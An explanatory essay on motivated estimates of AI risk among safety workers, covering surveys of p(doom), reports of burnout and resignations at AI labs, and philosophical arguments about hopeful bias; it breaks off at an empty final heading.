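# Morale, hope and motivated estimates of AI risk among safety workers

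## What is a motivated estimate of AI risk?

People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often make numerical estimates, such as the chance that a research project will succeed or that AI will cause human extinction. These estimates help them decide what to work on. The estimates also affect how willing they are to keep working, which gives them a reason to prefer one number over another.

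A researcher, for example, is building a method to detect deception in AI models. Her evidence supports a 30 percent chance that it will work. Two experiments have failed this month, and she would like to believe the chance is 60 percent because she has noticed that she gets more done on days when she thinks of it that way. A policy analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. He has been working more slowly since the spring, and he suspects that he would speed up again if he believed the chance was 40 percent.

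Both are safety workers, people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI through research, evaluation, policy or advocacy. An *estimate* is the probability a person actually gives to an outcome. The analyst's figure is his p(doom), the field's informal term for the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A *motivated estimate* is one that has moved because of the good that holding it would do, not because of evidence. The researcher's 60 and the analyst's 40 would both be motivated estimates, although hers is optimistic and his is pessimistic.

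A *licence* justifies holding a motivated estimate on the ground that the estimate is useful. The researcher uses one when she tells herself that anybody who believed 30 would quit, and that her quitting would do more harm than a false belief. She may be right, but her estimate is still motivated, because the word describes how she arrived at the number and leaves open whether she should hold it.

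The changes are larger than they look in percentages, as the odds show. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence, so the odds of success are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, at 30 percent and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, at 60 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the method works divided by how probable it is if the method does not. To justify moving from 30 to 60 percent, the researcher would need a result 3.5 times as probable if her method works as if it does not. The analyst would need evidence with a ratio of about 2.7 to justify doubling his 20 percent, and neither of them has the evidence they would need.

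A researcher can test whether her estimate is motivated by asking whether it would change if holding it brought no benefit. She can imagine that she has passed the project to a colleague and is about to start a job elsewhere, so her belief no longer keeps anyone working. If her estimate drops back to 30, the benefit was keeping it higher.

The test has to cover the past choices that shaped an estimate, as well as the moment of asking. Suppose she spent six months reading only the encouraging papers because they cheered her up, and then weighed them fairly. Imagining a change of job now would not alter her estimate of 60, because she has already done the reading. The estimate would change if she asked what she would now believe had encouragement never mattered to her. That is hard to know about oneself, so the test is better at defining a motivated estimate than at detecting one. Nearly every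 safety worker wants the work to succeed, and an estimate is motivated only if that desire shifted it.

### What can change while the estimate stays put

A safety worker can change what she says, her mood, what she pays attention to, or the assumptions she uses for planning without changing her estimate of AI risk. To other people, any of these changes can look like a change of belief.

The researcher may tell a new colleague that the method will work while her own estimate is still 30 percent. That raises a question of honesty, but her estimate hasn't changed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused industry executives of a similar gap, writing that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)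 reports his remarks. If this one man's account is accurate, the executives understate their fears in public, which is a different fault from talking oneself into an estimate. Surveys have a related weakness because they collect stated figures, from which readers must infer what respondents believe.

A researcher's mood and attention are also separate from her estimate. She can be cheerful with an estimate of 30 percent, and can spend a morning on the next experiment without thinking about the odds. She can also hope for an outcome, in the sense of wanting it, believing it possible and acting with it in view, without thinking it likely. An estimate can also frighten the person who holds it even if fear did not produce it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the group wrote, "I am scared,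 sad, and angry." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), quotes the line along with Kokotajlo's grounds, chiefly a new report on the pace of AI progress. On that account, the fear came after the forecast.

A *working assumption* is a proposition that one plans by without believing it more than the evidence warrants. The researcher may write next year's plan as though the method will work, because if it fails there will be nothing to plan. Working assumptions and motivated estimates can lead to different choices. Suppose she is offered a place on another project that would be equally valuable if it succeeded and has a 45 percent chance of doing so. If "the method will work" is only a working assumption, she still gives her own project a 30 percent chance and takes the offer, but if she has come to believe the chance is 60 percent, she stays where she is.

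Mowshowitz treats dates in much this way, preparing for an early one without assuming it is right. He thinks an AI able to take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He still rejects any plan that needs more time than that, as well as any plan that depends on 2027 and has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

### Reasons for a belief and reasons for wanting it

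Epistemic reasons, as philosophers call them, bear on whether a belief is true. A failed experiment, the record of similar methods and a flaw that a colleague finds in the code are epistemic reasons because they make the researcher's success more or less probable. Practical reasons bear on whether a belief is useful to have. If the researcher sleeps better at 60, or stays an extra hour, she has a practical reason to believe that figure, but no evidence of whether her method detects deception.

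An estimate's usefulness affects its truth only when it motivates extra work that raises the chance of success. A researcher who knows that she will work hard can then count her future effort as evidence and might honestly put the chance at 35 percent. She cannot honestly say 60 percent unless her effort makes that much difference, even if, as some argue, the extra work a biased estimate inspires would make up for the bias.

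Optimism about AI risk can still be an ordinary conclusion from evidence. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to come first and trigger protective rules in time. This is a claim about how governments behave, so a critic can challenge it with cases where governments ignored warnings, and someone who believed it because of the evidence would have to reply.

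A pessimistic estimate can also be an ordinary response to evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used to think there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by about 2030, and now gives 2027 as the date. The biggest influence on the group's new dates was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. One might object that this gives one report a lot of weight. Mowshowitz instead complains that people who changed their forecasts because of the report should have done so months earlier. Both objections are about how people handled the evidence, not about their motives.

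People who think AI risk is small seldom take jobs reducing it, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from safety workers' average estimate. That average would be high even if none of them had inflated their estimate to make the problem seem more urgent.

### Why AI risk leaves room for motive

Wishful thinking is harder to detect in an estimate of AI extinction risk than in a weather forecast, which can be checked the next day. AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", International Business Times reports, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate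 it."

People hold such numbers loosely. In a discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update*, a set of forecasts for AI milestones, one commenter compared their own dates with those of two forecasters, then partly retracted the comparison after more thought, remarking, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". Nothing there suggests a motive, but wishful thinking can easily influence an estimate that changes when the person reconsiders it.

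Debate among informed people does not always bring their estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, which it described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers offered prize money for accuracy and had the participants debate in teams. According to *the extinction tournament*, a commentary on the results, the two groups should have converged but did not. A worker whose estimate has drifted cannot count on colleagues to correct it, since they disagree among themselves.

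Estimates of AI risk vary widely enough that motive could influence them, but the variation doesn't show that it does. Informed people may differ because they start from different assumptions, know different things or read the question differently, so estimates would vary widely even among disinterested forecasters.

### How far current forecasts differ

The largest recent set of risk estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers publishing at leading AI venues since 2016. Its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The main risk question asks for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier,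 and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. If a safety worker raised an estimate from 10 to 25 percent for the sake of urgency, about a quarter of these researchers would still have given a figure at least as high.

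Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The exact wording of the risk question seems to matter little. AI Impacts says in the *FAQ* on its methods that four variants drew similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the fourth.

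Language models' answers vary much less than those of human experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the same question. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence of what people would forecast if their motives had no influence, because the models learned from human writing, including writing that discusses these very numbers. Each model's figure is also the mean of five runs, which smooths out some of the scatter.

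Other surveys cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event caused directly by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert estimate of the chance by 2100 was 2 percent if slow progress to 2030 leaves AI a capable assistant, and 10 percent if rapid progress lets it match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Each figure assumes one scenario, so neither is an overall p(doom).

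Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Institute's median expert gave only a 5 percent chance of a much less severe disaster by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because Hubinger gave the higher figure for a narrower event over a shorter period.

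Other estimates depend mostly on how the outcome is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual, where "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. An expert could expect such a catastrophe and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

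Forecast arrival dates vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The table compares its milestone definition and dates with those of AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast | Source |
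|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | AI researchers, December 2024 | Even odds by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Machines can take over every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | Even odds by 2098 | Portfolio |
| AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if AGI comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
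| An AI that can take over AI research | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Mowshowitz |
| An AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | Mowshowitz |

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is odd, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not explain why the gap was so large, but thought that differences in definition and phrasing might contribute. A safety worker could cite the same survey for either comfort or alarm, depending on which date they chose.

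Differences in wording explain less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Institute's panel. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that all white-collar work can be automated before 2028. That is close to the Institute's idea of AGI, although the Institute adds a limit on cost. The Institute's median expert gives AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered months before the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates, so newer evidence may explain part of the difference. It does not explain all such disagreement, since Mowshowitz had the same report and still put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50 percent.

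## Are AI safety workers burning out for lack of hope?

The researcher who wants to believe 60 percent argues that anyone who believed 30 percent would quit. Her argument would be stronger if safety workers were already burning out because they expect to fail. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, claims that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. According to the post, these workers don't expect their work to succeed and believe they will die if it fails.

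Burnout here means lasting work-related exhaustion and loss of motivation. The post's evidence comes from people its author knows in the field. Many of them felt bad, took a few weeks or months off, and had the same problem when they came back. If overwork had been the cause, rest should have helped. But the same thing would happen to anyone who returned to the same manager, the same hours or a contract about to run out, so the observation is evidence against simple tiredness but doesn't show that hopelessness was the cause.

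### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risks, factory farming and other large problems. He described the results in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in these areas. Some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway, so each question drew about 60 to 110 answers. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field.

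Greenberg's team gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
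| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected with the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, was surprised that so many had thought of leaving when so few seemed to have either disorder. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a good deal without fitting the particular pattern of either one.

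The 59 percent figure for burnout is broad. It includes everyone who reported some experience of burnout, which Greenberg said could mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. It could therefore include people who recovered after one bad winter as well as people who could barely work.

Some people have since quoted these figures as data on AI safety workers, assuming that those workers resemble the rest of the sample. They may well be similar, or they may be worse off, but Greenberg gave no separate results for AI. The sample also included campaigners against factory farming and people who build the effective altruism community. It is hard to say whether 59 percent is too high or too low. People who were struggling may have been more eager than others to fill in a survey about psychological challenges, but anyone who had already left the field because of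 exhaustion probably did not receive it.

### How many of the burnt out could be hopeless?

Greenberg did not say how many respondents chose both burnout and hopelessness. The two totals still limit the possible overlap if they come from the same group of respondents, which they probably do because both options were on one list.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents reported burnout, and 29 percent chose "depression or hopelessness". The claim that lack of hope causes burnout is strongest if everyone in the second group was also burnt out. Even then, 30 percent of respondents, or 51 percent of the burnt out, reported burnout without hopelessness. If hopelessness were no more common among the burnt out than among everyone else, about 17 percent of respondents would have both problems and 42 percent would have burnout alone, so 71 percent of the burnt out would not be hopeless. The true share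 is probably between 51 and 71 percent, because exhausted people are more likely than others to feel hopeless.

The forum post's claim that hopelessness is "usually" behind burnout requires it to be behind more than half of cases, but it could be behind at most 49 percent. That shortfall is too small to refute the claim by itself. With 80 respondents, for instance, about 47 would have reported burnout and 23 hopelessness, and one more hopeless person would have lifted the maximum above half. A bigger problem for the claim is that reaching the maximum requires every hopeless respondent to be burnt out, nobody to have chosen the combined option for depression alone, and the hopelessness to have come first in every case.

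The survey may undercount lost hope. A researcher who has stopped believing in her project might not describe herself as hopeless, especially if the only survey option for hopelessness also mentions depression. AI workers may also have less hope than animal campaigners, and those with the least hope may have quit. These possibilities leave room for the claim but are not evidence for it.

Hopelessness may also be a symptom of burnout or depression rather than a cause, as *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* acknowledges. The post suggests two ways to tell. If a person feels hopeless about most plans, including ones unrelated to AI, she probably has a mood problem that is affecting her view of AI. And if she has given AI safety low odds for years but felt fine for most of that time, those odds are probably not why she is miserable now.

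A single survey cannot show whether burnout or hopelessness came first. For example, a student might think about AI safety all day, neglect the rest of his life, and burn out. He might then become depressed because he can no longer do the work that matters most to him. If he filled in Greenberg's survey at that point, he would choose both burnout and hopelessness, even though overwork came first.

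Therapists who treat people working on existential risks described something similar to Rodriguez. Many of their patients are excited at first by the importance of the problem. Later they feel a constant low-level sense of emergency, check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop. The stress eventually turns into burnout, and some patients alternate between bursts of intense work and exhaustion. 80,000 Hours reports that one survey respondent had gone from "frantic and anxious" to "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Another wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". These people exhausted themselves because they thought their work could matter, which is nearly the opposite of hopelessness.

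The therapists also saw hopelessness in patients who had found the problem harder than they expected. Rodriguez spoke to only a couple of therapists, and therapists see only people who seek help, so their accounts cannot show which pattern is more common. A few survey respondents complained that they had no way to report that working on these problems had improved their mental health. They had felt hopeless before they began, and less so once they had something to do.

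### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute and the labs

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times published an article headed "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". Much of it concerns the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, including unreleased ones. Several AISI employees have gone on sick leave because of stress and are receiving counselling, according to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a South Korean account of the article.

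The reports of sick leave and counselling both come from unnamed people. ПРАЙМ's *FT* (2026), a Russian agency's summary, attributes the reports of low morale and fatigue to four unnamed sources, who blamed a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast companies were improving and deploying the technology. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, also cites four people who described the strain of testing deadlines. These outlets all draw on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds no confirmation. The reports also refer only to "several" employees and give no rate. Without the staff size or sick leave levels from earlier years, a reader cannot tell how unusual the Institute is.

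The article is more useful for the causes that insiders named, which included the workload from testing deadlines, and management. A former AISI employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. Kommersant adds that competition between companies leaves too little time for checking models, which makes the checks worse and wears out the people doing them.

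Fear also played a part. A former AISI researcher said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed, because models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. The researcher saw something reckless in how companies released the technology, and described colleagues who kept asking whether anything could stop it. The specialists' alarm seems to be a response to evidence, since it came from what they had seen models do.

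An unnamed Google DeepMind employee came closest to describing a lack of hope, saying that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. The employee told the newspaper that many people were quitting or taking leave for their mental health, and that some felt they were losing control while others felt they were making something truly harmful. According to SBS, the employee also brought up an April dispute in which Google staff objected to the use of the company's AI in classified work for the US Department of Defense. An employee troubled by that might be quite optimistic about the technical side of safety and still hate not knowing how the technology would be used.

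### What the resignations of 2026 tell us about morale

More than 12 senior researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the past two years while voicing concerns about safety, by the Financial Times' count. These departures are a poor measure of morale among safety workers, because the reasons people gave were mostly about what their employers were doing, and some of the best-known people who left did not work on safety.

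Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, when he resigned with a public letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes the letter. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he might take a degree in poetry. The Independent points out that he gave few specifics. His complaint about values suggests a moral conflict, although a person in that position may also be worn out.

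Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he helped to build the systems that safety workers worry about. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he also told the BBC his former colleagues were frightened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, which limits how much he could know about morale across the company.

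Coxon's post had 142 million views on X within days, and members of Congress called for new AI rules. He wanted AI development to slow down, and he would have had little reason to appeal to the public if he had thought that impossible. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind, warned that people may have little time left to prevent AI from destroying humanity. His warning is very dark, but it also assumes that prevention is still possible.

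Of the people named in these accounts, Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, spoke most directly about mental health. In February, while still at the company, he wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). He then asked what would be left for humans to do once AI became too good at everything. Later in the year he quit and moved back to Vietnam, saying that the damage to mental health from building something extremely intelligent is real and frightening. His case connects a bleak view of AI with distress but does not show that the view caused it, and his question in February was about human purpose as much as survival.

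Public resignations are a poor sample because people who leave exhausted may have less reason to publish a letter than people who leave in protest. The count of about 12 also cannot be converted to a rate, because it does not include how many senior researchers stayed.

### Short contracts and long hours

A rival explanation is that AI safety workers burn out because they are ambitious young people competing for status in a field with few permanent jobs and no clear end to the working day. Those conditions affect people in much the same way in jobs that have little to do with AI.

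Those who favour this explanation compare Greenberg's figures with surveys of early-career academics. In a Nature survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, while 45 percent of Greenberg's sample had considered leaving or cutting back. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42 percent often had imposter thoughts. A meta-analysis of PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24 percent and of anxiety in 17 percent.

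The questions differ too much for a close comparison. For example, the 24 percent of PhD students with symptoms of depression are not comparable to the 29 percent in Greenberg's survey who chose "depression or hopelessness". His finding on clinical disorders is a better match, and he said that very few respondents had one. On that measure the academics may be worse off. Explaining these numbers doesn't require a special illness caused by thinking about extinction.

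Safety workers may also prefer to explain their distress in flattering ways, such as by attributing exhaustion to worry about humanity's fate rather than to rejected applications or answering messages late at night. The lack-of-hope explanation could therefore be popular partly because it is flattering. That would be a reason to check it more carefully, though it could still be true.

Others reply that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If safety workers are about as distressed without those pressures, they say, something else must be causing their distress, and the prospect of catastrophe is the obvious candidate.

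This reply depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many are not. People who run training programmes for the field expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time positions in 2025. The first figure counts places over a year, while the second counts jobs at one time and is probably too low. Still, temporary work is clearly a large part of the field. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5 percent had done another. MATS, a research training programme, has recently accepted 4 to 7 percent of its applicants.

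A fellow who must reapply every few months has a practical reason to keep working in the evening and to wonder if she is good enough. Job insecurity could therefore explain the two most common answers in Greenberg's survey, trouble switching off and imposter syndrome, at least as well as lack of hope does. The evidence for this explanation is also incomplete, because Greenberg did not report what contracts his respondents had, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many safety workers have stable jobs.

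To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to compare burnout among safety workers on permanent and short contracts, and within each group compare those who expect their work to succeed with those who do not. If the pessimists burned out more often even in secure jobs with reasonable hours, the lack-of-hope claim would have real support. On present evidence, hopelessness is one of several causes of burnout, and there is little reason to think it is the usual one.

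### What a more hopeful estimate could cure

A hopeful estimate could help a safety worker whose exhaustion does come from thinking her work is futile. If the researcher with a 30 percent chance of success struggles to start work each morning because she expects to fail, believing the chance is 60 percent might help her start.

Even for her, *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* starts with a rational assessment of how likely the work is to help, not with raising the estimate. The post advises readers to stop if the chance is too small, because their low mood is then a useful signal. A researcher who has already raised her estimate to feel better can no longer use it to decide whether to stop. She might spend another two years on a project that her own evidence suggested she should leave.

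For long-shot work that is still worth doing, the post suggests choosing enjoyable tasks, picturing success for a few minutes a day, spending more time with hopeful people and asking hopeless friends to talk less about their hopelessness for a while. That may be kind advice to someone in a bad state. But by the post's own reasoning, people form beliefs socially, so the advice could raise someone's estimate of the chance of success without any new evidence, much as reading only the encouraging papers would.

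For some hopeless people, a more accurate estimate of the risk would also be a more hopeful one. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. Someone who moves from certainty to a 90 percent chance of catastrophe because she realizes she cannot justify certainty is making an ordinary correction, which needs no special justification. But the researcher at 30 percent has an estimate that already matches her evidence and leaves plenty of room for success.

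A hopeful estimate could make things worse for people who are driven by guilt. Rodriguez said that her guilt and cycles of sprinting came partly from feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg agreed that a person who thought she could make no difference might feel less responsible. If the researcher comes to believe that her method has a 60 percent chance of working instead of 30 percent, she may feel that she gives up twice as much with every evening off. Guilt was nearly twice as common as hopelessness in Greenberg's survey. A bias that relieved hopelessness and deepened guilt might harm more workers than it helped, although nobody has measured either effect.

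The effect also depends on which estimate becomes more hopeful. The policy analyst could lower his p(doom) from 20 percent to 10 and sleep better. But he might also decide that he is less needed, since the belief that the stakes are high is part of why he took up the work, as well as part of why he loses sleep. Raising his estimate of how much his own work helps would avoid that drawback, but it would expose him to the guilt that Rodriguez described.

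Many of the pressures that safety workers report would remain whatever they believed. A fellow whose contract ends in December would still have to find another contract. A tester at AISI who persuaded herself that her tests were very likely to prevent a disaster would still have to test the same models by the same deadlines, and she might find it harder to take a day off.

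## What is the best case for allowing a hopeful bias?

A hopeful estimate might be worth having even for someone who is nowhere near burnout, because people may work harder when they expect to succeed. The researcher who gives her method a 30 percent chance, for example, might start earlier in the morning when she likes her odds. Philosophers and economists have offered several arguments for letting such a person be more optimistic than a neutral observer would be. All of them assume that a hopeful belief benefits the person who holds it, which experiments can partly test.

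### James's climber

The American philosopher William James gave the best-known example in *Is Life Worth Living?*, a lecture from 1895. A climber is stuck on a mountain and can escape only by making a terrible leap. If he trusts that he can make it, he will. If he dwells on his doubts, he will hesitate until he is trembling, jump in despair and fall. James thought the climber should believe he can make the leap, since either belief will prove correct once he acts on it.

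James gave no numbers, but suppose that a confident climber clears the gap 80 percent of the time and a doubtful one 40 percent of the time. A climber who puts his chances at 80 percent, and is confident as a result, is right. One who puts them at 40 percent, and is doubtful as a result, is also right. He can't choose between the two beliefs by looking at the width of the gap, because each is accurate once he holds it, and he would be foolish to pick the one that halves his chances. He would overestimate his chances only if he told himself that the leap was certain, and the extra confidence would help only if it made him jump better still.

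The climber example therefore supports less optimism than the researcher would like. The extra work her confidence inspires might justify an estimate of 35 percent, but not 60 percent.

The climber's situation also differs from the safety worker's. He has no other way down, must act at once, and will learn nothing more about the gap before he jumps. She could join another project, she will have new results next month, and a doubt that makes her run one more check may improve the method. If the climber had been choosing between two ledges an hour earlier, he would have wanted an unbiased estimate of both gaps.

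A year later, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), James set out when a person may believe ahead of the evidence. Two hypotheses must both strike her as real possibilities, and she must be unable to avoid choosing between them. The choice must be momentous, which rules out small stakes, choices she can reverse and opportunities that will come again. The evidence must also be unable to settle the matter.

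James was defending religious faith against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that Clifford cared only about avoiding error. People also want to gain truth, and someone who never believes beyond the evidence will miss some truths. Evidence cannot settle how much risk of error to accept in order to miss fewer truths.

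An estimate of a research project's chances seldom meets James's conditions, because the choice is not forced. James argued that the choice of a religion is forced, since a person who waits for proof goes without it in the meantime. A researcher can put the chance of success at 30 percent and still work on the project. James also measured belief by willingness to act, and thought a faith that led to no different action would be superfluous. If the researcher would run the same experiments at 30 percent as at 60, his argument gives her no reason to raise her estimate.

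He also thought that most scientific questions could wait, because people only record the facts of physical nature and lose little by suspending judgement. But he admired investigators who badly want one answer to be true and are just as nervous about being fooled, not indifferent ones. The researcher could want success that much and still put the chance at 30 percent.

Another of James's examples fits some safety work better than the climber does. A few robbers can rob a whole train of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins him. If the passengers each believed the others would join in, they would all resist.

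Some goals in AI policy have this structure. Suppose the policy analyst is trying to get several companies to accept a common testing rule, and each will accept only if it expects the others to. Shared confidence could bring about the agreement, which would make the confident estimate accurate. But the people who must act have to share that confidence. A passenger who privately convinces himself that the whole carriage will rise, and then stands up alone, is likely to be shot. Similarly, an analyst who talks himself into optimism changes only his own mind, and the agreement may not depend on what he believes.

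### Staying committed after bad news

Most safety projects last for months or years and bring many setbacks, so they resemble a doctorate more than a leap. In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul ask how a reasonable person could keep going through such a project. People often abandon goals they still value because setbacks have made them doubt they will succeed. Yet someone who quit whenever an alternative looked more promising would need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult.

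Morton and Paul describe a doctoral student who gets a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on, misses several deadlines and waits longer than expected for her advisers' comments. Each of these is some evidence that she will not finish. They think that once she has committed to the doctorate, she may ask for stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectation of success. They call the amount of evidence she requires her evidential threshold.

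They argue that evidence about a distant goal often supports more than one reasonable conclusion, and that a person may then use a standard of evidence that suits her practical needs. The student has to decide every week whether to carry on, so she needs some protection against despairing too early, which the observer doesn't need. Usefulness affects how readily the student changes her mind, but she never treats it as evidence that she will succeed.

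They put several limits on this. The student must still use her bad grade in deciding how to work, and must keep track of bad news as it accumulates, until at some point she lowers her expectation sharply. She may not reinterpret what she knew before she started, so an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes cannot make it reasonable to hope for a world-class running career by resolving to have one. The higher threshold also applies to good news, which protects the student from getting carried away by one success.

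Suppose the researcher's estimate was 40 percent before this month's two failed experiments, and a neutral colleague thinks it should now be 30. If the failures are hard to interpret, Morton and Paul's argument might justify her staying at 40 for a while, but not moving to 60. She may be slow to give up a reasonable estimate, but she needs evidence to raise it. Staying at 40 would still be motivated to a small degree, because she would drop to 30 sooner if she handed the project to someone else.

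The argument is harder to apply to people who think in probabilities, as many safety workers do. Morton and Paul develop it mainly for someone who simply believes or doesn't believe that she is likely to succeed, and don't work out the details for numerical estimates. A researcher who gives her method a 40 percent chance of working might see ten independent results, each 0.9 times as probable if the method works as if it doesn't. One result should lower her estimate to 37.5 percent, so she loses little by disregarding it. All ten should lower it to about 19 percent, but if she dismisses each as too weak to matter and never adds them up, she will still be at 40. The requirement to keep track of the evidence prevents this, but it is the part that someone trying to stay cheerful is most likely to neglect.

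Morton and Paul also exempt people for whom failure would be especially harmful. A student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it might lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay alert to signs of failure. Their reasoning concerns harm to the person who persists, but one could extend it to a safety team whose failure would leave a dangerous model undetected.

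The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects in *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) that the account has trouble reconciling how a person reasons before and after she commits herself. On Morton and Paul's view, a student who has not yet picked a subject may rule out English after one disastrous paper, but once she has chosen physics she should not give it up over one bad exam. She might wonder why her decision should change how much a bad mark counts. Morton and Paul could answer that she had no need for protection against despair until her decision gave her something to persist in.

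Morton and Paul describe earlier work in which Marušić argued that when an action is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by making a decision, and should not predict our own failure from other people's. They reply that in a difficult project nobody knows at the start whether effort will be enough. This is persuasive in the researcher's case because, although running the experiments is up to her, the method may fail however hard she works.

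### Bénabou and Tirole's model of procrastination

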